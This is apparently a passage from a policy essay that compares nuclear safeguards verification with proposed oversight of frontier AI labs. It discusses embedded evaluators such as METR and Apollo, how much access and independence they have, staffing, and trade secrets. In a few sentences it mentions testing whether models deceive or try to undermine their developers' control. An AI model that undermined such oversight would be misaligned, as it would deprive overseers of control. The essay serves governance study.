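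In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University ran a two-day research sprint in which about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students analysed arms control data. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classifies 99 verification mechanisms by who carries them out. The counts for multilateral agreements below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

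| | Parties' own inspectors | Institutional bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |

Two countries that make an agreement nearly always do the checking themselves. Institutions were responsible for only about a fifth of all mechanisms in the data, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications (those that follow a suspicion). It makes sense to give these cases to an institution, because a country can easily dismiss a rival's accusation as politics.

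The numbers are small, though, and if two of the nine had gone the other way, the institutions' share would have dropped from 69% to 54%. The 99 mechanisms are not independent observations either, because each agreement contributes about three on average. The two teams also report different numbers of agreements. Chennery and colleagues count 31, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33. The data cover only 1959 to 2015 and show what negotiators wrote down, which may differ from what inspectors did. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states have tended not to request formal challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

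*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, tries to measure how strict verification was by scoring agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections were automatic. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, at 54 to 59. The paper attributes this to political symmetry, since both sides had the same reasons and ability to demand strict checks.

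The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the fourth-highest score, 49, but it does not fit this explanation because the IAEA inspected only one of the parties. The scoring also favors bilateral treaties, because it rewards provisions on national surveillance, for example by satellite, and all ten promises in the database not to interfere with such surveillance are bilateral.

The sprint does not settle which design would suit AI. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, want a new multilateral inspectorate.

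### National checkers in December 2026

An international verifier starting work now would find four kinds of checker already in place or on the way.

| Checker | Who appoints it | What it may see | What can be withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | The government | Models that companies provide | Confidential details |
| Auditors for six US companies | The company | Depends on its agreement with the company | Depends on the agreement |
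| METR at Anthropic | The company | Much of what an employee sees | Narrow redactions, but Anthropic has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | The company | Material within an agreed scope | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for delays |

By 2024, ten countries and the EU had agreed to form a network of government institutes, according to Belfield. China was not among them, though it had promised to set up its own institute. Some of these institutes get considerable access to companies' models. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published results of tests on two of OpenAI's most capable models with their safeguards switched off. The institutes are independent of the companies but belong to governments, so an international verifier would have to treat their findings much as the IAEA treats those of a state system.

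Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement stems from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

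Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the closest access so far, for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools.

The terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's safety claims for METR using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

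OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

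Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

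The complaint about authority is more serious than the one about social ties. Few people can do this work, so some ties are probably unavoidable, and METR deserves credit for disclosing them. The Euratom treaty gives the Commission's inspectors a right of entry that a court can enforce, whereas METR has access because Anthropic chose to grant it. A government could fix this by guaranteeing access in law and appointing the evaluators itself. It could charge the companies for the work, as Britain's ONR does with nuclear operators. METR's use of Anthropic's equipment raises a smaller problem, familiar to the IAEA from shared cameras. The evaluators need some way to confirm that the company's systems are showing them everything.

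Redactions do less damage if readers know about them. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at a company's request, except where the report said otherwise. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. The European Commission could have done something similar for the B30 pond at Sellafield.

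### Where the comparison strains

A government may be more tempted to protect an AI company than a uranium plant, because the company may be central to its economy and its armed forces. Other countries would then need a way to report their suspicions. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which began to consider national intelligence after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq but kept the ability to assess it independently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. This is a good idea if the triggers are reliable, but a trigger that responded to every new data centre would soon require more inspections than the inspectors could carry out.

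Any of the four designs would be hard to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international arms control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would have to recruit many of its people from the companies and would lose many back to them. An American evaluator hoping for a job at an American company has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but long bans on later employment would make recruitment even harder. ABACC's inspectors also come from industry, though national rivalry gives them a reason to be strict.

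Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence in AI than they were at Resende, where the IAEA could follow the pipes and leave parts of the centrifuges covered. Trager and colleagues imagine a discovery that makes training ten times more efficient. A model trained just below a threshold of 10²⁴ operations could then match one that used to need 10²⁵, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold. But telling an international body about the discovery might reveal it to rivals. The regulator could instead compare how much computing a model used with how well it performed, without seeing the algorithm. That would work for models a company had declared, if it reported the computing honestly.

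Inspection methods may also go out of date quickly. The 1997 chemical weapons rules still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release, until recently the usual practice, is no longer enough. A model might cause serious harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring.

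Nuclear safeguards agreements leave the details to Subsidiary Arrangements, which are easier to change. An AI agreement could likewise put the right of access and the duty to keep records in its main text, and leave the tests to an annex that experts revise every few months. This would be only a partial remedy, because revisions would still need both sides' consent, so a government that disliked a new test could delay it.

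### Lessons that depend on physical material

The nuclear rules about who checks whom do not depend on any property of uranium, so they could also apply to AI. An AI verifier would need its own evidence, a free choice of what to test, and access that the inspected party could not withdraw. The more likely a partner is to conceal a violation, the less the verifier should rely on it. It would also help if the verifier published the standard a national body had to meet to qualify for lighter inspection, which the IAEA has never done to ABACC's satisfaction.

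Methods that depend on conservation of matter can be applied to chips but not to models, because a thief can copy a model without removing anything. Turning plutonium metal into part of a bomb takes at least a week, and a state may be able to seize stolen material before then. But a thief can run a stolen model as soon as they have enough chips, and recovering one copy does not remove the others.

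For models, an international verifier would therefore have to put more effort into preventing theft and watching training as it happens. National bodies have an advantage in both tasks because they can be on site every day, so the verifier would depend on them most for the work that it would find hardest to repeat.
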